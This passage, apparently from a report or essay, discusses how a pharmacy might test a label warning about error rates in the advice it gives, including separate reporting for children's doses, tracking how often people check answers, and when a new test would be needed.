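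The pharmacy should report results for children's doses separately, since accepting a wrong dose can do far more harm than rejecting correct advice about storage. It should also record how often people in each group check answers. If people check more but still accept the wrong doses, the label has worked and the problem is the sources they use or how they read them.

The pharmacy wouldn't need to repeat all this whenever it updated an error rate. The European Commission lets drug companies rely on tests of similar leaflets when they can justify it, and the pharmacy could do the same if only the figures had changed. It would need a new test if the label's layout changed, or if another subject became the most dangerous. It should also follow some customers for several weeks to see whether alarm fatigue weakens the label's effect.
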